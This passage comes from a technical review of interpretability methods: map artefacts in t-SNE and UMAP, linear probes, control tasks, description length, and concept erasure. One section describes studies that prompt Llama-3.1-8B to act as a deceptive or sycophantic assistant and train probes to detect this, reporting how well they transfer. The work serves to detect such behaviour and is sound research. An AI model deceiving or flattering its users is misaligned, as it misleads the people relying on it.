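The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart. The loss doesn't require a sum over all pairs like Z, so the program can process one edge at a time, pulling its two points together and pushing one of them away from a few random points. This made UMAP much faster than the t-SNE software of 2018. It mapped three million word vectors in about 200 minutes, compared with several days for t-SNE.

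De Bodt and colleagues attribute the main difference between t-SNE and UMAP results to UMAP's stronger attraction, which makes clusters more compact. In the Wikipedia maps, UMAP separated large topics more clearly, while t-SNE emphasised smaller ones such as individual countries. Both methods take the distances between vectors as given, so a coordinate with massive activations can determine which points count as neighbours unless the researcher rescales or removes it.

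### From clusters in the data to clusters in the map

A 2018 theorem by Sanjeev Arora, Wei Hu and Pravesh Kothari, summarised in *EmbedOR* (Saidi, Hickok and colleagues, 2025), gives conditions under which t-SNE keeps clusters separate. If distances within each cluster are all close to one value and distances between clusters are much larger, t-SNE produces a map in which two points from the same cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any point outside it. The proof applies to a version of t-SNE that differs from the popular software, and Saidi and colleagues knew of no comparable result for UMAP.

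Researchers usually need the reverse inference, from clusters in the map to clusters in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that it fails. They measured cluster strength with the silhouette score. If a is a point's average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster, the point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b). A dataset's score is the average over its points. A score near 1 means tight clusters far apart, 0 means almost no separation, and negative scores mean overlap.

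Bergam and colleagues proved that for every clustered dataset, there are other datasets with the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity but a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero. In one of their constructions, the map has a perfect silhouette score of 1, while the data can have any score between 0 and 1.

Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies every exponential in the formula for p(j|i) by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). This factor appears in the numerator and in each term of the denominator, so it cancels. The affinities stay the same, the same σᵢ still gives the chosen perplexity, and t-SNE solves the same problem as before.

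Suppose the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them. The distances are then 1 and 2, so every point has a silhouette score of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 104. A point in the same cluster still has exp(3/(2σ²)) times the affinity of a point in the other cluster, because this ratio depends only on the difference of 3, so the map stays the same. But the distances are now about 10.05 and 10.20, and the silhouette score falls to 0.15/10.20, or about 0.015.

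An easy way to construct such data is to give every point a new coordinate of its own, equal to √50 for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 to their squared distance. Independent noise in high dimensions has nearly the same effect, because random vectors there are almost at right angles. The invariance is therefore useful too, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, since t-SNE can reveal clusters that noise has almost hidden, although the map doesn't show how weak those clusters were relative to the noise.

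They also built an impostor dataset from real measurements of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The two t-SNE maps were hard to tell apart, although the impostor's clusters were far weaker. The impostor kept the order of all the distances, so its map correctly showed which cells were most alike, but it did not show that the differences were now tiny.

### Similar data, different maps

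Multiplying all distances by the same factor also leaves t-SNE's output unchanged. Shrinking a dataset and then adding a constant to its squared distances can bring it arbitrarily close to a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart. So every map that t-SNE can produce also arises from data that are almost a simplex, and two nearly identical datasets can have completely different maps. Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances among 200 points by about 1% and got very different maps.

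Those changes were deliberate, but a much simpler change can alter the map when the distances between points are nearly equal, as they often are in high-dimensional data. In one test, t-SNE clearly separated 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions. Adding one point at their overall mean destroyed the separation, because that point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. Bergam and colleagues also tested embeddings of 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics, made with the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 points placed between clusters halved the map's silhouette score for the topics.

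Many researchers reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE. This breaks t-SNE's exact invariance to adding a constant to every squared distance, but Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar maps from data with very different cluster strengths. UMAP isn't exactly invariant to this change either, but its map of the blood-cell impostor kept its clusters, and its maps of near-simplex data also varied widely. UMAP's graph is, however, invariant to adding a constant to every distance itself, because this leaves d − ρ unchanged.

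Extreme outliers disappear from t-SNE maps for a different reason. The formula for pᵢⱼ gives every point, however remote, a total affinity of at least 1/(2n). Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it so that outliers would have a definite place in the map. But t-SNE can match that affinity only by putting the outlier fairly near other points. Bergam and colleagues proved that, in large datasets, the gap between one point and the rest cannot exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest, or 3.3 map units if that diameter is below 1. In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the diameter. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the others, while PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones apart.

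### Continuous data torn apart

t-SNE and UMAP can also show gaps where the data have none. Saidi and colleagues took noisy samples from shapes whose connected parts they knew, including circles, a rolled-up sheet and a branching tree. UMAP broke connected parts into pieces in every dataset. Both methods also broke up a continuous sequence of developing stem cells. The results on known shapes are stronger evidence, because Saidi and colleagues judged gaps in real data partly by the distance measure behind their own competing method.

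De Bodt and colleagues, including UMAP's lead author, Leland McInnes, report similar problems in their review. In data on growing brain tissue, UMAP and especially t-SNE showed separate clusters, while other methods showed the continuous development. In maps of human genomes, a person with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two.

UMAP can keep continuous data connected. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied a network that decodes radio signals. They found no strong clusters in its activations, and the UMAP map showed a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. But when they used UMAP to reduce the dimensionality of the activations before clustering them, the results varied erratically between layers and settings.

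Some critics have compared these maps to reading tea leaves. De Bodt and colleagues defend them as a way to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means. A map can reveal something nobody thought to look for. Their own maps of scientific abstracts revealed clusters of retracted papers, and other maps have exposed duplicated samples and wrong labels. This defence is compatible with the theorems, because a researcher who then tests a cluster doesn't need the map to show how strong it is. But it doesn't justify using a map as the only evidence that a model separates two concepts.

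### Checking a map

An easy check is to repeat the map with several random seeds and several values of the perplexity or the number of neighbours. These settings strongly affect the map, and bad choices can make it misleading (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025, *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*). Evidence on which method is more stable is mixed. McInnes and colleagues mapped subsamples of a million cell measurements and found UMAP much more stable than t-SNE. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) resampled other data and found that distances varied more in UMAP's maps. Stability is also not enough, because the blood-cell impostor would pass this check, having the same affinities as the original at every perplexity.

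Researchers can check a map for tears and false neighbours by measuring how many of each point's k nearest neighbours in the data are also among its k nearest in the map. Two common scores separate these errors. Trustworthiness falls when distant points become neighbours in the map, and continuity falls when neighbours in the data end up apart. Saidi and colleagues suggest drawing lines on the map between points that are close in the data, so a long line marks a probable tear.

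If the points have labels, researchers can examine the neighbour graph before laying it out in two dimensions. For each point, Van der Hoorn and colleagues calculate the share of its total connection weight that goes to points with the same label, and how many of the points with that label it is connected to. If the graph doesn't reflect the labels, there is no reason to expect the layout to show them as clusters. If the graph does reflect them but the clusters are missing from the map, the problem is in the layout.

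None of these neighbour checks would detect the impostor, because its neighbours are in the right order. Measuring the strength of clusters requires distances in the original space, for instance a silhouette score calculated from the activations. De Bodt and colleagues likewise warn against using clusters found in a two-dimensional map for later analysis. Weak but real clusters can have a low silhouette score. In the worked example with a score of 0.015, every point is still closer to all of its own cluster than to any point in the other. The score is easier to interpret when compared with the score of similar data without clusters.

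The same comparison works for the map itself. A researcher can draw as many random points as there are activations, with the same mean and covariance, and map them with the same settings. If the random points form islands as distinct as those in the activation map, the islands in the activation map are not evidence of clusters. McInnes and colleagues did something similar with points drawn uniformly at random from a cube. With a small number of neighbours, UMAP showed structure that came only from chance variation in the sample. The risk is greatest in small, noisy samples, and they advise particular care below 500 points.

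## Probes: reading a property from activations

To read a property from activations, researchers label a set of inputs for that property, record the activations and train a probe to predict the labels from them. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP work without labels, so they can miss a property that accounts for little of the variance.

### Building a probe

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used a fairly typical procedure to build probes for deception in Llama-3.1-8B. They put each of 306 true facts into two conversations. The opening instructions told the model that it was an honest assistant in one and a deceptive assistant in the other. In both, the model's reply was the same fact with the last five words removed, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. They labelled each conversation honest or deceptive according to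 its instructions.

They recorded activations only on the tokens of the fact, because the instructions contain the word "honest" or "deceptive" and a probe on the instruction tokens could succeed just by detecting that word. But attention can carry the word's influence to later tokens, so the probe might still detect the instruction to deceive rather than an intention to deceive.

Bajwa and Poesio fitted the probes on 80% of the facts and held back the rest for testing. They chose a layer by five-fold cross-validation on the training data. They fitted on four fifths of that data, scored on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been scored. Both versions of a fact stayed in the same fifth. The AUROC reached 1.000 at layer 12 of 32. Choosing the layer by its score on the final test data would have biased that score upwards.

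### Three ways to fit a linear probe

A linear probe gives each activation x a score w·x + b, and the methods differ in how they choose w. The simplest is the difference of the class means,

w = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ is the average activation with the property and μ₋ the average without it.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

P(property | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))),

and chooses w and b to minimise −Σ log P(correct label) + λ|w|². If a plane separates the training data perfectly, making w longer always reduces the first term, so without the penalty λ|w|² the fit would never settle.

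Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the mean difference for the spread of the data,

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where Σ is here the covariance matrix within the classes. This direction has the largest gap between the class means relative to the spread around them. With fewer examples than coordinates, Σ has no inverse. Shrinkage solves this by replacing Σ with (1 − γ)Σ + γσ²I, where σ² is the average variance of the coordinates, I is the identity matrix and γ is between 0 and 1.

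LDA with γ = 1 gives the same direction as the mean difference, and logistic regression approaches that direction as λ increases. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the directions given by logistic regression and LDA without shrinkage converge as the number of examples increases.

For example, suppose that activations have two uncorrelated coordinates. The class means differ by 4 in the first coordinate and by 2 in the second, but the first is much noisier, with a standard deviation within each class of 4, compared with 1 in the second.

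| Method | Direction w | Gap between means ÷ standard deviation along w | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (4, 2) | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| LDA, γ = 0.5 | (0.33, 0.42) | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| LDA, γ = 0 | (0.25, 2) | 2.24 | 0.94 |

The first and last directions are 56 degrees apart. If the noise is correlated, a probe can even give a large weight to a coordinate whose mean is the same in both classes, because subtracting that coordinate cancels noise in another. The weights of an accurate probe therefore don't show where the model represents the property.

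No method is best in every case. On conversations unlike the training data, Bajwa and Poesio detected deception and high-stakes situations best with logistic regression, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) best with the mean difference. They also report that in a 2024 study of truthfulness, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found the mean difference less accurate than logistic regression in Llama-2-7B but about equal in the 13B and 70B versions. One advantage of the mean difference is that it doesn't require estimating the covariance matrix, which has over eight million distinct entries in 4,096 dimensions.

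The number of examples a stable probe needs is less clear. Huang (2025) proved in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* that a probe restricted to the top few eigenvectors of the data is stable if the estimation error is smaller than the gap between their eigenvalues and the next one. The required number of examples grows as 1/gap², so halving the gap quadruples it. Huang tested this only on simulated data. The result is also of little use if the property lies outside the top eigenvectors, as the language of a text did in some of the models Holmström and colleagues studied.

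### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing on held-out data reveals whether a probe has memorised individual examples, but not whether it has memorised words, because the same words occur in the training and test data. A probe for nouns could learn that "table" and "river" are nouns from vectors that only identify the word, and it would then label them correctly in new sentences.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as singular noun and adjective. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "ran" might count as an adjective in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task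 minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the MLP does nearly as well on arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe much more selective and barely lowered its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to limit a probe, but it did not help. With dropout, the large MLP's selectivity was 4.1.

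The probes also made different mistakes. The MLP often labelled singular names ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in a company's name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined signs that a word is plural with separate signs that it is a name, forming a category that ELMo may not represent.

Selectivity is harder to achieve on some tasks. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each vocabulary word always attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, while a simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0% and 82.4%. They concluded that the simpler probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure, so researchers may sometimes have to accept a less selective probe.

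Selectivity is still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends it as a baseline. But a control task detects only the shortcut it was designed to test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would work when transplanted into another run of the model. Early states worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

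### Amount of information or ease of reading

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued against restricting probes at all. They define the purpose of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which a representation R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the entropy of the labels in bits, and H(T | R) is the entropy that remains when the representation R is known. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss gives an upper bound. The loss is −log₂ of the probability the probe assigns to the correct label, and its average equals H(T | R) plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, which is never negative. The probe with the lowest average loss therefore gives the best estimate, however complex it is. For English parts of speech,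 H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had an average loss of 0.23 bits, so the representation held at least about 3.38 bits of information about part of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues also object that a lookup table is the best solution to a control task, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the score on a control task reflects only the probe, since a random tag depends only on the word, which the representation encodes. Its prompting-based probe got 74% of random tags right. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the other tests suggested the opposite.

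Pimentel and colleagues compare BERT with a simpler representation instead of with random labels. FastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about English parts of speech, and BERT left only 0.16 bits less. BERT did better than fastText in just five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its vector also determines the word, so even the best of 50 trained probes missed some of the information in BERT's vectors.

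Pimentel and colleagues prove that their own definition has an awkward consequence. If a model always gives different sentences different vectors, no information about grammar is lost. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about the language and give the same result for every such model, trained or untrained. They conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, but they don't propose a way to measure this.

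This largely settles the dispute, because the two sides are answering different questions. A strong probe is the right choice for testing whether someone could recover private information from activations. For learning what training has done to a representation, how easily a probe can read the property matters more. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* takes a similar view and defines usable information as what a reader with limited resources can extract. Unlike mutual information, it can grow from one layer to the next. Conditional probing measures only the usable information that a chosen baseline doesn't already provide.

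### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure in bits how easily a property can be read from activations. Suppose two people have the same n activations, but only one knows the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. With K possible labels and no probe, the message takes n log₂ K bits. With a probe, each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. But the receiver also needs the probe, so the bits needed to convey it count towards the length of the message.

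In the online code, the sender avoids transmitting the probe. She sends a first block of t₁ labels without one, and both people then train the same probe on that block. She uses the probe to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until all the labels have arrived. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations),

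where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Sending 1,000 yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits without a probe. If a probe trained on one representation guesses for the first 100 labels and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the message takes 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If a probe trained on another representation guesses for the first 800 labels before doing as well, the message takes about 830 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the property is much easier to read from the first representation.

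An alternative, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for weights that need less precision. The two codes gave similar results.

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment on parts of speech with a large MLP. On ELMo's input vectors, which ignore context, the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so the random tags seemed better represented by accuracy alone. The online code, however, took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational code also removed unneeded units from the two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, keeping 33 and 49 for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

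Code length and selectivity can rank layers differently by how well they represent a property. For parts of speech, ELMo's second layer has higher selectivity than its first (31.4 against 26.0), but the first has the shorter code (96 kilobits against 115). Random tags are harder to learn from the second layer, which raises its selectivity without making the real tags easier to read. Code length therefore measures more directly how easily a property can be read from a layer.

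### Truthfulness as a test case

Truthfulness probes show that a good held-out score does not guarantee that a probe will work on other kinds of statements. As Bajwa and Poesio recount, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers in 2023 to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that such probes fail in basic ways, for instance on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark took this to mean that the probes might be detecting features that merely correlate with truth in the training data, so they tested their own probes across different datasets.

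In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained the failure on negation with two directions. Let t be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Leaving out everything else in the activation,

h = t·g + t·p·q,

where g is a general truth direction and q is one whose meaning reverses under negation (here g and q need not have length 1). In affirmative statements p is always 1, so the mean difference between true and false is 2(g + q). Suppose that g and q are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 2. Projected onto g + q, a true affirmative statement scores 1 + 4 = 5 and a false one −5. A true negated statement scores 1 − 4 = −3 and a false one 3, so the probe gets every negated statement wrong.

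Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels q and leaves 2g. A classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on the two directions reached 94% accuracy on simple, unambiguous statements. Balancing the training data works only for confounds that researchers have already identified, and the data may contain others.

The same problem recurs in more recent work, which studies conversations rather than isolated statements. Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes for each of three behaviours and tested them on held-out data from the training dataset and on other datasets. The table gives the best AUROC in each case.

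| Behaviour | Held-out data of the same kind | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 (AI Liar); 0.706 (Roleplaying) |
| High-stakes situations | 0.996 | 0.774 (real conversations) |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 (arithmetic) |

In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive replies are identical and only the instructions differ, whereas in Roleplaying the replies differ under the same instructions. The near-perfect score on AI Liar therefore shows that the probe transfers to new scenarios built like its training data, and the score is based on only 54 examples. The arithmetic data likewise keep the training format, in which a professor states a belief and the model agrees or disagrees.

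Other researchers have reported much better results with 70B models, including 0.964 on Roleplaying and about 0.96 on the real conversations. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most likely reason, but they also cite a direct comparison in which the same high-stakes probe scored 0.887 on an 8B model and 0.916 on a 70B one. That difference is far smaller than the gap they want to explain, so the training data or other details of the set-up probably matter too.

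Probes can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can represent concepts linearly without a linear probe being able to read them. Under superposition, recovering the concepts requires a nonlinear method that relies on few of them being active at once. A linear probe can learn to cancel the overlaps between concepts that are common in its training data, but other concepts may interfere in new data. This fits the proof by Garg and colleagues that linear reading requires more width than nonlinear reading.

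### Predicting activations from features

Accuracy scores for different properties have no common scale. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed the speech model wav2vec2 and identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These figures don't show which property has more influence on the representation. Correlated properties are also a problem, because a probe for grammatical category may instead rely on the identity of the word.

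Shen and colleagues reverse the direction of prediction with an encoding probe, which predicts activations from a set of known features. The probe is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They measure its error as unexplained variance, the squared error divided by the total variance of the activations. To measure what one group of features explains beyond the others, they remove that group, refit the probe and record how much the error rises.

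In the basic speech model, removing the speaker's identity raised the error less than removing either the speech sounds or the acoustic features, although the speaker was easier to decode than the speech sounds. In the upper layers of a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers, by contrast, removing the speaker's identity left almost all of the variance unexplained, while removing the speech sounds made hardly any difference, even though an ordinary probe could still decode them. In BERT and the speech models, grammatical features improved the prediction even when the probe already had a vector for each word, so word identity does not fully account for the success of grammar probes.

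Comparisons between groups of features need care because larger groups can explain more. When Shen and colleagues reduced their 100-dimensional word vectors to 25 dimensions, the size of the acoustic group, the vectors' measured contribution fell to about 57% of its original value. Comparing the same features across models is safer. The method measures shares of variance, but Lampinen and colleagues showed in a small network that a property can be essential to a task while explaining very little variance.

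A good encoding model can also be used to derive an ordinary probe. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) model the vector for a sentence such as "the actor will see the chef" as a sum of terms, each binding a word to a role such as subject or object. They fit this model to the activations and calculate a linear probe for each role from it. These probes performed about as well as ones trained directly on the labels. Because they were not trained to classify, it is harder to argue that they had merely learned the task. So far, the evidence for natural language comes from sentences with one fixed structure.

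### Curved representations

For a property with many values, such as a number or a date, researchers often use linear regression instead of a classifier. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used it to predict the logarithm of a number from the activations on its tokens. Linear probes on these activations compared numbers much more accurately than the models did in their answers.

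Ordinary regression fits one direction along which the value increases, and it can miss much of a curved representation. If years lie on a curve that bends through several dimensions, a linear probe can single out a decade, for example by scoring the 1970s above both the 1950s and the 1990s. This would be impossible if the years lay along a straight line, because any linear score would then rise or fall steadily with time.

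Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, designed a probe that finds such curves, or surfaces for properties with two coordinates. Modell assumes that an activation is a sum x = φ(z) + η, where z is the value of interest, φ(z) is its point on the curve and η is everything else. The first stage looks for a smooth function f of the value that a linear probe can predict well, by minimising

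Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + penalties on large w and on sharp bends in f.

To rule out the trivial solution f = 0, f must have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The probe then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on. For days of the week arranged in a circle, the first two would be the sine and cosine of the day's angle. The second stage regresses the activations on each function fₖ to find the direction uₖ in which the model represents it. The estimated curve is φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

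Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7B with the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. At layer 16, the most easily read function was close to the year itself, which ordinary regression would also have found. But the probe found further functions, and combinations of the first five roughly separated the decades. With 17,381 places in the United States, it found functions that picked out many individual states. For release years, adding points on the estimated curve to the activations shifted the model's answers towards the chosen year. The effects were strongest at layers 8 and 14, and there were almost none from layer 20 on.

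This method does not determine which of several named shapes the data support best. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) addresses that question by comparing the shapes using statistical evidence. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (2026) extends linear probes to properties that are functions, such as a model's beliefs about every point in a space.

Flexible probes need more data. Modell estimates that the largest models may require tens of thousands of labelled examples, and suggests applying PCA first when the dataset is smaller. This risks discarding a property with little variance. The method also assumes that the value is independent of everything else in the activation. Release years probably violate this assumption, because musical styles and film genres change over time. Part of the estimated curve for time may therefore represent style.

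## Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can read a property that has no effect on the model's answers. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the language model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to the activations of every token in one of them. The model then had to say which sentence they had altered. Early in the model's training, a linear probe on the last token's activation identified the sentence in 98.3% of trials, while the model was right in 11.1%, which is chance for nine options. The information was present at the token where the model answers, but the model did not use it to answer. Even before any training, the probe was right in 37.2% of trials.

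Researchers therefore test for use by changing the activations and comparing the model's outputs.

### Removing one direction

The simplest intervention deletes the direction that a probe found. If w is that direction, with length 1, the activation h becomes

h′ = h − (h·w)w.

The dot product of h′ with w is zero, so the probe now gives every input the same score. Researchers often take a large drop in the model's accuracy as evidence that it needs the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

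Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the property is usually still readable. Jiang used three tasks with a known correct answer at every position:

- Parity: whether the number of 1s so far in a binary string is odd or even.
- S₃: which of six arrangements results from a sequence of permutations of three objects.
- Dyck-2: how deeply nested the current position is in a string with two kinds of bracket.

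Jiang trained four-layer models of width 128 in five architectures, including transformers and Mamba, and repeated each training run four times. Jiang also fine-tuned the small pretrained models Mamba-130M, Pythia-160M and, for brackets only, Pythia-410M.

Jiang removed one probe direction from the activations, then fitted a new probe to them. In 58 of 60 runs across the small models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. For a transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the removal, and for Mamba on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. A probe for several classes has several directions, and new probes still recovered accuracy when Jiang removed all of them.

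Jiang illustrates the problem using an activation that holds the same property twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first coordinate, then w = (1, 0). Removing the direction w leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. If the later layers use only the first coordinate, the model's accuracy collapses even though the activation still contains y. If they use only the second, accuracy doesn't change even though the model depends entirely on y.

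In the experiments, removing the probe's direction reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third on brackets and by between 0 and 4.9% on parity and S₃. Training new probes restored probe accuracy in both cases.

Removing a direction can also have no effect because the activations hardly vary along it. Jiang fitted the probes to standardised coordinates, and converting their weights back to the original scale inflates the weights on the coordinates that vary least. For Mamba-130M on parity, the resulting direction had no more variance than a random one, so the lack of a drop in performance was uninformative about whether the model used what the probe read.

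### Removing everything a linear probe can read

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes directions until linear probes fail.

1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the probe's directions from every activation.
3. Fit a new probe to what is left, and repeat until it does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased each property from the last layer's vectors and passed the result to the layer that predicts words. Removing many directions of any kind can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

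| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
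| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Erasing phrase boundaries did no harm at this layer, although probes could read them well. Erasing the coarse parts of speech did far more harm than removing random dimensions. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence that the model uses them, because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and removing random dimensions did almost as much harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance to the model, but six are too few to establish a general pattern.

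Erasing a property may also remove others that correlate with it. Elazar and colleagues therefore supplied the erased property's correct label as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to nearly its original level or exceeded it for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%.

Jiang applied INLP to the models whose accuracy had seemed unaffected by the removal of one direction. The study reports relative drops, meaning the accuracy lost as a share of the original accuracy above chance. On parity and S₃, erasure produced relative drops between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of small model and task, while erasing random subspaces of the same size produced drops of at most 0.04. The table gives the results for two pretrained models. Chance accuracy is 0.5 for parity and about 0.09 for brackets.

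| Model and task | Probe accuracy before | New probe after erasure | Relative drop | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, parity | 0.981 | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 0.980 | 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 0.985 | 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 0.987 | 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

The parity results show that these models depend heavily on the erased directions, though the drops varied widely between runs. They are less conclusive about whether the models depend on the property itself, because probe accuracy fell to chance before the limit of 256 directions in only four of the 16 runs in the table. Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds on the drop that complete erasure would cause. But as in the (y, y) example, a model can fail while the property is still readable. Small LSTMs on parity, for instance, lost 97% of their accuracy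 above chance after erasure, although a new probe was still 86% accurate.

We would also expect a model to need parity to answer a question about parity, especially in the last few layers, where Jiang erased it. We therefore learn more from this experiment about the two methods of removal than about the models.

### Erasure by equalising the class means

*LEACE* (2023) replaces INLP's repeated probes with a formula called least-squares concept erasure. It relies on a theorem that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because a linear probe's average score for a class equals its score at the class mean, so every class has the same average score. For a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, the average loss is at least the loss at the average score. Giving every input that shared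 score is therefore at least as good as using the probe.

For a property with two classes, let δ be the difference between the class means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of all the activations. If Σ has an inverse, the LEACE formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction measures the property along the direction that linear discriminant analysis uses, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ. The fraction is 1 larger at one class mean than at the other, so the subtraction makes the means equal. Among all linear maps with a constant term that make the means equal, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

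This helps explain why removing a probe's direction fails. In the (y, y) example, the class means differ along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0) for every input. Removing one direction can be enough to erase a two-class property, but it has to be the direction between the class means, which may differ from the direction of the probe's weights.

The guarantee covers convex losses but not every metric. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still distinguish two classes, as measured by AUROC, when the class means are equal. Suppose the scores in one class are 0, 0 and 3, and every score in the other is 1. Both means are 1, but the second class scores higher in two thirds of the pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

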